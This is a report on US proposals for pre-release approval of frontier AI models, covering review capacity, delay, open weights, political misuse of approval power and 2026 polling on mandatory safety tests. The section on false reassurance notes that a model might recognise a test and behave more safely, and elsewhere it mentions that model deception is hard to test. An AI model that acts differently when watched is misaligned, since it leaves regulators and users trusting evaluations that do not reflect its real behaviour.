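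Carpenter and Ezell also argue that an AI product is harder to define than a drug, which is fairly stable, because developers keep changing their models and other companies build on them. Responsibility is spread across all of these companies, and harm from AI may spread from one system or user to others. They don't rule out approval, since better tests and experience with lighter rules could solve some of these problems.

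The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers instead of tests by CAISI because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Competing verifiers might invent them faster than one agency. But a developer that can choose among verifiers may prefer a lenient one, so the government would have to check the verifiers' methods.

The history of drug approval better answers the objection that the tests are immature. The FDA had reviewed drugs before sale for 24 years when a 1962 law also made companies prove that their drugs worked, and its standards of evidence developed under that system. An AI regulator could begin with a few dangers that testers already know how to measure, such as hacking, and add others later. This argument is weakest for dangers such as deception by the model, where testers may not be able to trust a good result.

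In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, is more optimistic than Carpenter and Ezell about borrowing from the FDA. It recommends reviews throughout a model's life. The developer would be responsible for showing that the model is safe, and the regulator would be able to examine the evidence directly. Repeated reviews would deal better with updates but need more staff.

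Staffing may be the tighter limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. A regulator that received 20 submissions a year and spent 30 days on each would be reviewing an average of 1.6 models at any time. If each model also had four substantial updates a year, the regulator would receive 100 submissions and be reviewing about eight at once.

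Government reviewers would still have some advantages. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The government could charge developers for reviews, as the FDA has charged drug companies since 1992, and use the money to hire more experts.

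### Delay and the advantage to large companies

A month's delay can matter to a company whose rivals may soon overtake its model. Delay also hurts people who would have used the model, including those who defend computer systems against attacks. One remedy is to test the model during development, as the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would. Much of the review could then be finished by the time the company was ready to release the model.

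A deadline limits the delay but puts pressure on the reviewers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to get a boxed warning. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, a deadline can lead to worse decisions even when the agency meets it, and 30 days is far shorter than the FDA's usual deadlines.

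Large developers can withstand some delay. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had held back the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A start-up with a few months of cash might not survive a wait that long. A $20 million review would also take 0.2% of revenue from a $10 billion company but 20% from a $100 million one. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who is at the Center for Democracy & Technology and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, is among those who have warned of such "regulatory moats".

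In a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say the bill ties its requirements to large investments in AI research, so smaller developers can avoid the paperwork. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or has a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

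These exemptions for small companies work well as long as only large ones can build dangerous models. But research methods spread and computing gets cheaper, so a company below the threshold could eventually build one too. A rule based on a model's abilities would cover that company. The government could then pay for the tests to reduce the burden, which would help a start-up more than an exemption it might lose by growing.

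### Foreign and open-weight models

Congress can stop a company from offering an unapproved model to American customers, but it has little power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The lack of a licence would not deter an attacker from using that model. Strict approval rules could also lead American developers to release some models abroad first, unless the law covered foreign releases too.

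Congress could still reduce the risk in places it controls. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as deployment, so an American developer would have to go through testing before publishing the weights. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices but would not stop criminals from using them.

The strongest reply is that a delay can be valuable even if the same ability later appears abroad. If American companies reach a dangerous ability first, a review gives defenders time to repair their systems before that ability is widely available. The benefit depends on how long the American lead lasts. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model two weeks later, a 60-day review of the American one achieves little and may leave defenders with worse tools than attackers have.

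Approval by default is also riskier for open weights. If the NSA misses its deadline for a hosted model, the government may still be able to get the model switched off later, but it cannot recall weights that have been published. A law could therefore allow automatic release for hosted models but require an explicit decision before a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model.

### The power to say no

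An official who can block a product can use that power to reward friends, punish critics or extract concessions on unrelated matters. The government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 made this concern more concrete. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that when the administration later cleared GPT-5.6, it formalised government approval for releasing frontier models.

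Those events show how much discretion officials may claim, which is a reason not to give them more. But officials used that discretion without an approval law, so rejecting such a law would not remove it. A statute could limit it by publishing the standard, requiring written reasons and letting companies appeal to a court.

Proposals differ on when a court would review a government decision to stop a model. In the Senate negotiations, a company could challenge the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge before stopping a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Requiring a judge's approval first protects a company better from an arbitrary order like the one Anthropic received in June, but it could leave a dangerous model in use while the case is argued. Congress could allow a short emergency suspension that ended automatically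 unless a judge extended it.

Political risk also depends on who makes the decision. Jayapal's framework would have Congress itself approve the largest companies, so a company's right to operate could depend on its relations with the majority party. An agency that judges models against a published test would have less room for favouritism. But the more closely a law limits officials' judgement, the harder it is for them to stop a danger nobody foresaw.

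### False reassurance and the Boeing 737 MAX

Approval can make people less careful. In the example with 20 models, 1.2% of those that pass are still dangerous, yet customers might treat the government's approval as proof of safety and switch off their own monitoring. The error rate could also be much higher than the regulator believes if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves more safely as a result.

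The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen even in an industry with long experience of safety checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

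Certification was compulsory, but the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's final report on its investigation, published in 2020, describes cases in which such employees knew about problems and did not tell the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

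The FAA's checks after release failed too. After the first crash, the agency's analysis estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash followed.

Congress responded by keeping certification but tightening the FAA's control over delegated work. Regulators delegate this work because manufacturers have many more engineers and know their own products best, which is also true of AI developers. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator has too few experts to notice what the company leaves out.

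The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations, which is safer than having a developer's own employees certify its models. But if the developer chooses and pays the organisation, it could face some of the same pressure to approve them. Schiff writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the monitors must be "truly independent". Government evaluators would not be paid by the developer, although those who work inside a company for years may come to share its views or hope for a job there.

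Liability can keep a developer careful after its model is approved. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology also favours liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. If approval brought such an exemption, companies would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator missed.

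## Do people want safety tests required or left to companies?

Most Americans want the law to require safety tests for the most advanced AI models. In 2026 polls that offered a choice between mandatory and voluntary tests, about two-thirds preferred mandatory tests and about a fifth preferred voluntary ones. In polls without the voluntary option, more than 80% usually favoured a requirement. People are less keen on the government running the tests and would rather have independent experts do it.

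### Polls that offered a choice

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the questions and results from a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute, which does research and polling on AI, ran the survey on 10 and 11 June, just over a week after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing.

One question was "Which approach to reviewing advanced AI models would you prefer?" Under voluntary review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models before release". Under required review, they would have to submit those models for a government safety check before the public could use them. Of the respondents, 65% preferred required review, 22% preferred voluntary review, and 14% were not sure.

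The government does the testing in both options. The voluntary one closely resembles CAISI's agreements with developers, so the 22% who chose it did not necessarily want companies to check their own work. In a question that addressed self-checking more directly, voters chose between company-led standards, with each company judging whether it met them, and standards that the federal government would set and check. They preferred the government-led standards by 62% to 24%.

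In a third question, 68% chose a formal review before release, which the survey compared to the review of new drugs, and 20% chose "light-touch oversight". The second option left most testing to the companies and had the government step in mainly after problems occurred. This result is harder to interpret because a voter could dislike either part of that option.

A May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, had a similar result. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% wanted companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards. But all 750 respondents were Republican voters, so these figures don't describe Americans in general. The group itself favors mandatory testing and had written to the White House that week to recommend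 it, as Rocco mentions in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62% of Republicans wanted required review, 24% preferred voluntary review and 14% were not sure. Support for required review was lower than in the Republican-only poll, which did not offer "not sure" as an answer to this question. Among Republicans in the Institute's survey who chose one of the two options, 72% wanted required review (62 out of 86). The two polls therefore agree closely, even though one was about independent tests and the other about government review.

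Most voters prefer compulsory safety measures to a temporary ban on more powerful AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the June survey, compares these two policies and no regulation in pairs. Voters preferred compulsory measures to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a separate poll of voters in places with close elections, found 81% for compulsory measures and 6% for no regulation in states with competitive Senate races. In toss-up House districts, the result was 81% to 8%.

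### Polls about a requirement alone

Other pollsters have asked whether people support a requirement without offering voluntary testing as the alternative. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with family life, asked this in a poll with the polling company YouGov on 7 May 2026. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it. The White House was considering compulsory vetting at the time, but the order Trump signed in June made it voluntary, so the 82% does not measure support for that order.

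In June, 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, according to *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) by the polling company Verasight. The question had no neutral answer, so the remaining 11% were opposed.

Two polls from the autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in, had similar results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". Quinnipiac published the poll on 30 September, the day after six companies signed the White House Accord. Its interviews ended on 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), so the poll does not show what people thought of the Accord.

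In October the Republican polling firm Inquire asked likely voters in Iowa and Ohio about ten AI proposals. In Iowa, 85% supported government safety testing before deployment, as did 87% in Ohio (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 8–10 May | 750 Republican voters | Should the law require independent testing, should companies test voluntarily, or should there be no testing standards? | 71% required, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
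| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review before release? | 65% required, 22% voluntary, 14% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | The same voters | Government-led or company-led safety standards? | 62% government, 24% companies, 14% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | The same voters | Support or oppose a bill requiring safety tests before public release? | 71% support, 13% oppose, 16% not sure |
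| Institute for Family Studies | 7 May | 1,000 Americans; the result is for voters | Support or oppose the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety? | 82% support, 4% oppose, 14% neutral |
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | Support or oppose requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Support or oppose requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
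| Inquire, according to Stanciuc | 19–22 October | 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio | Support for government safety testing before deployment | 85% in Iowa, 87% in Ohio |

Someone who supports a requirement might be just as happy with voluntary tests. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% of respondents supported a bill that would require tests before release, after hearing arguments for and against it. When the same people were asked to choose between required and voluntary review, 65% chose required. The small gap suggests that most supporters of a requirement prefer it to a voluntary system. The comparison is rough, because companies would conduct the tests under the bill, while the government would conduct the review.

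In the same survey, 59% supported the existing voluntary programme of government tests and 23% opposed it. Support was lower than for the bill. If many voters wanted tests but disliked compulsion, the voluntary programme should have done better than the bill.

Support can fall when people consider a law's details. In a July poll paid for by Anthropic, which favours such laws, 75% of Massachusetts voters backed a state bill on AI, according to GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston. The bill would require major developers to write safety frameworks, and it would set up a commission to consider measures such as outside audits. But support for nine specific rules averaged 56%, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting urgent safety problems and penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

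### How strict a requirement do people want?

Verasight found 89% support for making companies publish the results of their safety tests, the same as for independent review. Support was 80% for a much stricter measure, letting the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". Most people who want tests therefore also seem willing to let the government act on a bad result.

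Republican voters gave a similar answer in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll in May. If national security experts had determined that a model posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, 81% would let the government delay its release until someone dealt with the risk, and 8% would not.

In both questions, somebody has already found the danger. A person could want the government to stop a model known to be dangerous but object to a two-month wait for every other model. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll accepted slower development without being told how long the delay would be.

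Another question in the Republican poll, meant to distinguish two kinds of approval, offered two descriptions of much the same policy. Half of the voters chose a safety review like the FDA's for new drugs, which is itself an approval system, and 41% chose a rule that the government must approve AI systems before release. Only 9% chose neither, which suggests that few of them objected to the idea of government approval.

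### Differences by party and age

Democrats and Republicans differ much less on required tests than on many other political questions. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of each party supported the bill requiring tests before release. Democrats preferred required review to voluntary review by 70% to 19%, and Republicans did by 62% to 24%. The survey included only about 340 or 350 people from each party, so chance could explain much of the 8-point gap in support for required review. Independents gave nearly the same answer as Republicans, 62% to 22%. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review.

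Republicans can be more supportive than Democrats when a proposal comes from their own side or concerns national security. In an Institute for Family Studies survey, 90% of Trump voters supported a plan from his White House, compared with 79% of Kamala Harris voters. The institute also asked about evaluating AI for national security and for effects on children and families, without mentioning the White House. Overall support was 88% and 87% respectively, and the two groups of voters were equally in favour. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government tests for national security risks. The University of Maryland also found slightly more support among Republicans (84%) than Democrats (81%) for making AI programs pass a government test before use.

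Republican voters are more divided when they have to choose between safety and deregulation. In Inquire's poll, Republicans chose AI safety measures over fewer rules by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. In each state, 67% of all voters chose safety measures, even if the United States was not always first in the AI race. Republicans in Massachusetts also supported the nine state rules less than other voters did.

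The parties differ more on how fast AI is developing. An October survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that about three-quarters of Democrats, but only about half of Republicans, thought it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Many Republicans who are comfortable with AI's pace therefore still want compulsory tests.

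The AI Policy Institute found a larger difference by age. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred required review, compared with 65% of all voters. The other half of young voters includes people who were not sure, so required review was still ahead in this group unless almost nobody was unsure. Young voters were also less worried about AI. In the same survey, 41% were more concerned than excited about its growth, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 and over.

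Verasight also found stronger support among older adults. Among those aged 65 and over, 63% strongly supported making companies disclose their test results, compared with 47% of those under 30. The Institute for Family Studies found large majorities in favor of safety checks in every generation it reported.

But the AP-NORC survey found the opposite pattern for worry about AI, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. It took place in October, four months after the AI Policy Institute's survey, and covered all adults, not just likely voters. Young people may have become more worried over a summer of AI break-ins, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of young people. The AP-NORC survey did not ask about compulsory tests, so it does not show whether young people now support them more strongly.

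### How much the issue matters to voters

People can want a law without caring much whether it passes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September 2026 poll that asked 1,502 registered voters which issues they cared about, and AI came last of 13. The poll was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose failed campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed, so the organisation would have had little reason to make AI look unimportant.

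The voters Inquire polled seemed more motivated. More than seven in ten in both Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to support a Senate candidate who backed AI safety measures. It is easy to agree when a poll asks about a single issue, but actual candidates also have positions on prices, healthcare and immigration. A member of Congress who opposes compulsory tests may therefore not lose many votes over it, even though most voters disagree.

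In June, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they expected AI to matter more in politics, and 15% expected it to matter less.

### Who should do the testing?

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, asked Americans who should test AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

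These figures add up to 157%, so people could choose more than one tester. At least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government (72 + 48 − 100). The 37% who chose companies may also have wanted outside tests, so that figure probably overstates support for leaving testing to companies.

The same survey shows that people will accept a role for companies in writing the rules. While 54% wanted the government to create rules for AI developers, 53% wanted companies to work together on shared ones. Only 16% thought each company should be able to write its own. The AI Policy Institute found a preference for government-led standards, by 62% to 24%, but its question made people choose between government and companies when many may be content with both.

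Distrust of the industry helps explain why people want someone else to check its work. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Verasight poll, 43% of adults thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In May, 82% of Republican voters agreed that large technology companies should not be allowed to police themselves.

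People do not especially trust the government either. In June, while Anthropic and the government were in dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to decide whether Anthropic's model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the other 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. In October, the AP-NORC survey found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

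More people want the government to have the final say on AI safety than want companies to have it. In Verasight's survey, 49% wanted the government to decide when it disagreed with a company about safety, 16% wanted the company to decide, and 35% were not sure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were almost equally likely to choose the government.

The MONITOR Act, with its independent testers and government regulator, matches the public's preferences fairly well. The American AI Security Act, which would assign the tests to the National Security Agency, matches them less well. The public would not necessarily reject it, though, because large majorities in Iowa and Ohio supported government testing when Inquire offered no other tester. Gallup's question did not specify who would choose and pay the independent experts, and people might trust them less if the developer did.

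### Other countries

In Britain, a 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group Control AI found that 87% of people would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. None of the American state laws requires such proof.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* found in October 2023 that most people in each of nine countries agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. The other countries were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, South Korea and the United States. The British government commissioned the survey before hosting a summit on AI safety that year, and the polling company Deltapoll interviewed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each country.

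Fewer people supported evaluation by a government-backed safety institute than by independent experts. Support for an institute ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, and in Britain it was 62%, 14 points lower than for independent experts. Gallup later found a larger gap in the same direction in the United States. Because the preference for independent testers had already appeared in other countries, it is not only a reaction to the Trump administration.

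Deltapoll did not ask in either question whether tests should be compulsory, so the survey does not measure how many people would have accepted a voluntary system. It does show that people can want tests without being pessimistic about AI. More people in Singapore expected AI's benefits to outweigh its risks than the reverse, and the opposite was true in Britain, yet support for independent tests was equal in the two countries.

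## Do people want checks before release, after it, or both?

Most people seem to want both. In a 2025 survey of American adults, 79% favoured making certain AI programs pass a test before use, and 78% favoured government audits of programs already in use. The questions were about AI that makes decisions about people's lives, such as who gets a job or a loan, not about frontier models. The survey also doesn't show which check people would choose if they could have only one.

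### How the Maryland survey worked

Researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Unlike most pollsters, they explained each policy before asking for a decision. The full questionnaire, in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes about 20 minutes. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material for accuracy and balance, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

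People first read a briefing on what AI can do, its benefits and the harm it has caused. The briefing described how a government can either act only after a product has harmed consumers or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

People then read a proposal for compulsory approval of new AI programs that would make important decisions in fields such as healthcare, banking, housing and employment. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would test a program before use to see whether it followed regulations and good practice, protected data and avoided unintended bias. A program that failed could not go into general use.

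Next came five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation. People rated how convincing they found each one.

| Argument for tests | Found it convincing | Argument against | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm, not just react to it | 83% | The government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | 84% | Industry can act faster and has already promised to test | 64% |
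| AI errors have done irreversible harm, such as false accusations of benefit fraud | 84% | Companies are already legally liable for harm | 62% |
| Companies have used AI to profit at their customers' expense | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups of people worse than others | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

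A majority found each argument against the tests convincing, and the one about biased officials convinced the most people. Many people must therefore have found both sides convincing. In the first pair, about timing, at least 43% did (83 + 60 − 100). But 39% found the argument for prevention "very convincing", compared with 20% for the argument for waiting.

Finally, people rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable", and said whether they favoured or opposed it. Although 79% favoured it, only 70% rated it above 5, so at least 9 percentage points of the support came from people who found it just tolerable at best.

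The next proposal was that the government could audit programs already in use, or hire independent bodies to do it, and companies would have to fix any problems and distribute a corrected version. The reasons given were that some programs had gone into use without a test and that programs can change over time. The questionnaire included no separate arguments for or against audits, so people answered after reading ten arguments about tests before use. Again, 70% rated the proposal above 5.

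The questionnaire presented audits as another way to prevent harm. Respondents read about two approaches to the timing of checks but did not have to choose between them.

### How many people want both?

The Maryland researchers have asked about the same two checks several times. The table combines their 2025 results with those in two Program for Public Consultation reports, *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

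| Date | Sample | Favoured a test before use | Favoured audits of programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,610 registered voters | 81% | 77% |
| July and August 2025 | 1,202 adults | 79% | 78% |
| February 2026 | 2,509 adults | 78% | 74% |
| May and June 2026 | 19,564 adults in competitive states and House districts | 71% to 85%, depending on the place | 58% to 77%, depending on the place |

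Audits were slightly less popular than tests each time, and the gap was wider in the competitive states and districts. The wording may partly explain the wider gap. People there saw two short questions side by side, without a briefing or arguments (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground in the Battleground?*, 2026). One was about requiring new programs to pass "a government-designed test", and the other was about allowing the government to audit existing ones. The audit question no longer mentioned independent auditors, whom many Americans prefer to the government, or the duty to fix problems.

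The Program for Public Consultation chose its 2026 questions because its earlier, more detailed surveys had found support in both parties (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026). National support for tests before use barely changed between 2025 and 2026. The fall in support for audits, from 78% to 74%, could be due to chance, since each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points.

The published results don't include the share of people who favoured both checks. In 2025, 79% favoured tests before use and 78% favoured audits, so the share who favoured both must have been between 57% (79 + 78 − 100) and 78%. At 57%, another 22% would have wanted only tests and 21% only audits, while at 78%, almost everyone who wanted one check would also have wanted the other.

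The true share who favour both is probably nearer the upper limit, because groups with more support for tests also had more support for audits. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 93% favoured tests and 92% favoured audits. Among independents, the figures were 63% and 65%. The largest gap between support for tests and audits in any party, age, income or education group was 6 points, among people aged 18 to 34, who preferred tests.

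### Do these answers apply to frontier models?

The programs in the Maryland questions resemble the "high-risk" systems in the EU's AI Act. A system that sorts job applications could pass every proposed test without anyone checking whether its underlying model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The briefing named ChatGPT and Claude as examples of AI and mentioned fears of uncontrollable systems, but the survey didn't cover those fears until later.

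People might judge AI used for decisions such as loans differently from frontier models. A wrongly rejected loan applicant can appeal, and an auditor can find a pattern of bias by comparing thousands of decisions, so checks during use are fairly effective. If a frontier model helps someone release a pathogen, an audit the following month is too late to prevent the harm. But people can easily imagine an unfair loan refusal, and may care more about preventing it than about a danger they find remote.

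Support for tests before release does seem to extend to the most advanced models, since large majorities in other polls wanted them. The evidence on audits is weaker. Auditors in the Maryland proposal would examine an AI program directly, while those under the Illinois law on frontier models will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The 78% who favoured the audits in the Maryland proposal might not be satisfied with those required in Illinois.

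### Powers to stop a model

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), about four in five American adults supported letting the federal government "block the release" of a risky AI system. That wording covers models the public has not yet received, so the result doesn't measure support for withdrawing a model that people already use. Withdrawal would disrupt their work but might be the only way to stop the harm.

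The AI Policy Institute came closer that month by asking whether there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Among likely voters, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%) gave similar answers. Agreement was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74%.

The question did not specify who would control the switch, when they could use it or how it would work. Someone could agree because they think a company should be able to stop its own malfunctioning agents, without wanting the government to have that power. The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey describes several possible methods, including restricting the computing hardware that a model needs, cutting off customers' access, and disconnecting a data centre's power or network. Unlike many other questions in the survey, this one included no argument against the switch.

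Voters may also not have considered that "guaranteed", taken literally, would prevent developers from publishing the weights of the most powerful models, since nobody can switch off every downloaded copy.

British surveys have asked more directly about products in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people how important it was for the government or independent regulators to have four powers: to stop the use of a harmful product, monitor risks, develop safety standards and get safety information from developers. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 88% thought the power to stop a harmful product's use was important.

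The report's list of powers describes this one as letting a regulator act if a product "causes harm", but its results describe a risk of serious harm to the public as enough. The difference matters for frontier models because a regulator that needed proof of actual harm might be able to act only after a disaster. The list did not include a power to require tests before release, so the survey cannot show whether people value that power more or less than this one.

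In late 2025, a later poll by the institute asked 1,928 British adults about checks both before and after release. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% supported a power to halt the use and distribution of AI tools found to cause harm, 85% supported removing harmful tools from public access, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 71% must have supported both mandatory tests and the power to halt harmful tools (82 + 89 − 100). In the same poll, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. The slightly higher support for the power to halt tools therefore does not mean that people prefer action after release. Parker, who works at the institute, uses the results to argue for making AI "safe before sale".

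### Opinion on the June 2026 shutdown

Verasight surveyed people about the US government's action against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 18 and 19 June, roughly a week after Anthropic had switched off both models. 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic on whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough to say.

That lack of familiarity is unsurprising, since only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude. Even among adults under 30, who were the most likely to know of it, 53% had no opinion on the dispute. Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and Democrats also trusted the government more, according to Verasight.

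Of the people who picked a side, about 68% chose the government, but Verasight did not ask whether they approved of the shutdown. Someone could trust the government to judge a model's safety and still think cutting off every customer was excessive, or distrust the government in general but think it was right this time. The question also offered no option for people who trusted neither side or wanted independent experts to decide.

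The result therefore gives little support to either side in the argument over the shutdown, but it suggests that people can hold firm views on AI safety in general without following a particular case. When Verasight asked who should usually have the final say in such disputes, the share without an opinion fell to 35%.

### The missing poll question

None of these polls made people choose between checks before release and checks afterwards with all else equal. The closest is the AI Policy Institute's June question about "light-touch oversight", which combined testing by the companies with later government action. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (64%) to choose a formal review before release instead, but that gap could reflect views on timing or on who does the testing.

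A better question would use the same testers and the same consequences throughout, so that only the timing changed:

> Suppose independent experts check the most advanced AI models for serious dangers. If they find one, the government can stop the public from using the model until the company fixes it. When should the law require these checks?
>
> - Only before the public can use a model
> - Only while the public is using it
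> - Both before and during public use
> - The law should not require these checks
> - Not sure

Most people would probably choose both, judging by the Maryland results. The pollster would then have to ask those people a second question:

> Checks before release would delay each new model by about two months. Checks during use would cause no delay, but the model could harm people before the experts found the danger. If the law could require only one, which would you choose?

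The two-month delay is an assumption, so the pollster could vary it between respondents to see how long a wait they would accept. Half of the sample should see the options in the opposite order. A separate question about models that anyone can download would also be useful, because the government could not withdraw them.

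## How far can the polls be trusted?

The polls leave little doubt that most Americans would accept compulsory safety tests for advanced AI. The exact share is less certain because results vary with the question wording, the answer options and the choice of respondents. The polls also show little about how much delay or expense people would tolerate, or whether the issue changes how they vote.

### How wording moves the answers

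In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters eight questions about federal oversight of AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for government tests of national security risks, after respondents had just read critics' warning that such tests could give the government too much influence over private companies. It was highest when respondents chose between mandatory safeguards and "no regulation", under which users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. Few people would find that alternative attractive. But the questions also described different policies, so wording doesn't explain the whole 19-point range.

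The result of a forced choice depends heavily on the alternative. In the same survey, 57% of voters preferred a ban on new data centres in their community to data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with AI safeguards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell even further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory safeguards. A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, but they may not like either much.

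Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Suppose 20% of respondents agree with everything, and the rest favour an "off switch" for AI by 60% to 40%. Then 68% will agree that there should be one (20 + 0.8 × 60). If the pollster asks instead whether there should *not* be one, 52% will agree (20 + 0.8 × 40). The two results add up to 120% because the 20% who agree with everything are counted in both.

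The AI Policy Institute put three statements of this kind to voters, without reversed versions for comparison. Agreement ranged from 82% to 86%, higher than support for any policy in the eight oversight questions. One statement combined two claims, that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, so someone who doubted the risk had no clear way to answer. Still, acquiescence probably doesn't account for most of the agreement. Even if 20 of every 100 respondents agreed with everything, 66 of the other 80 must have wanted the off switch for the total to reach 86%.

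The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Before choosing between required and voluntary review, voters read two questions that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, as well as red tape and slower innovation. This could have raised or lowered support for required review.

### Comparing three results

Three pollsters asked in May and June 2026 whether people supported checks on AI models before release. Their results look quite different, partly because they gave people different answers to choose from.

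| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
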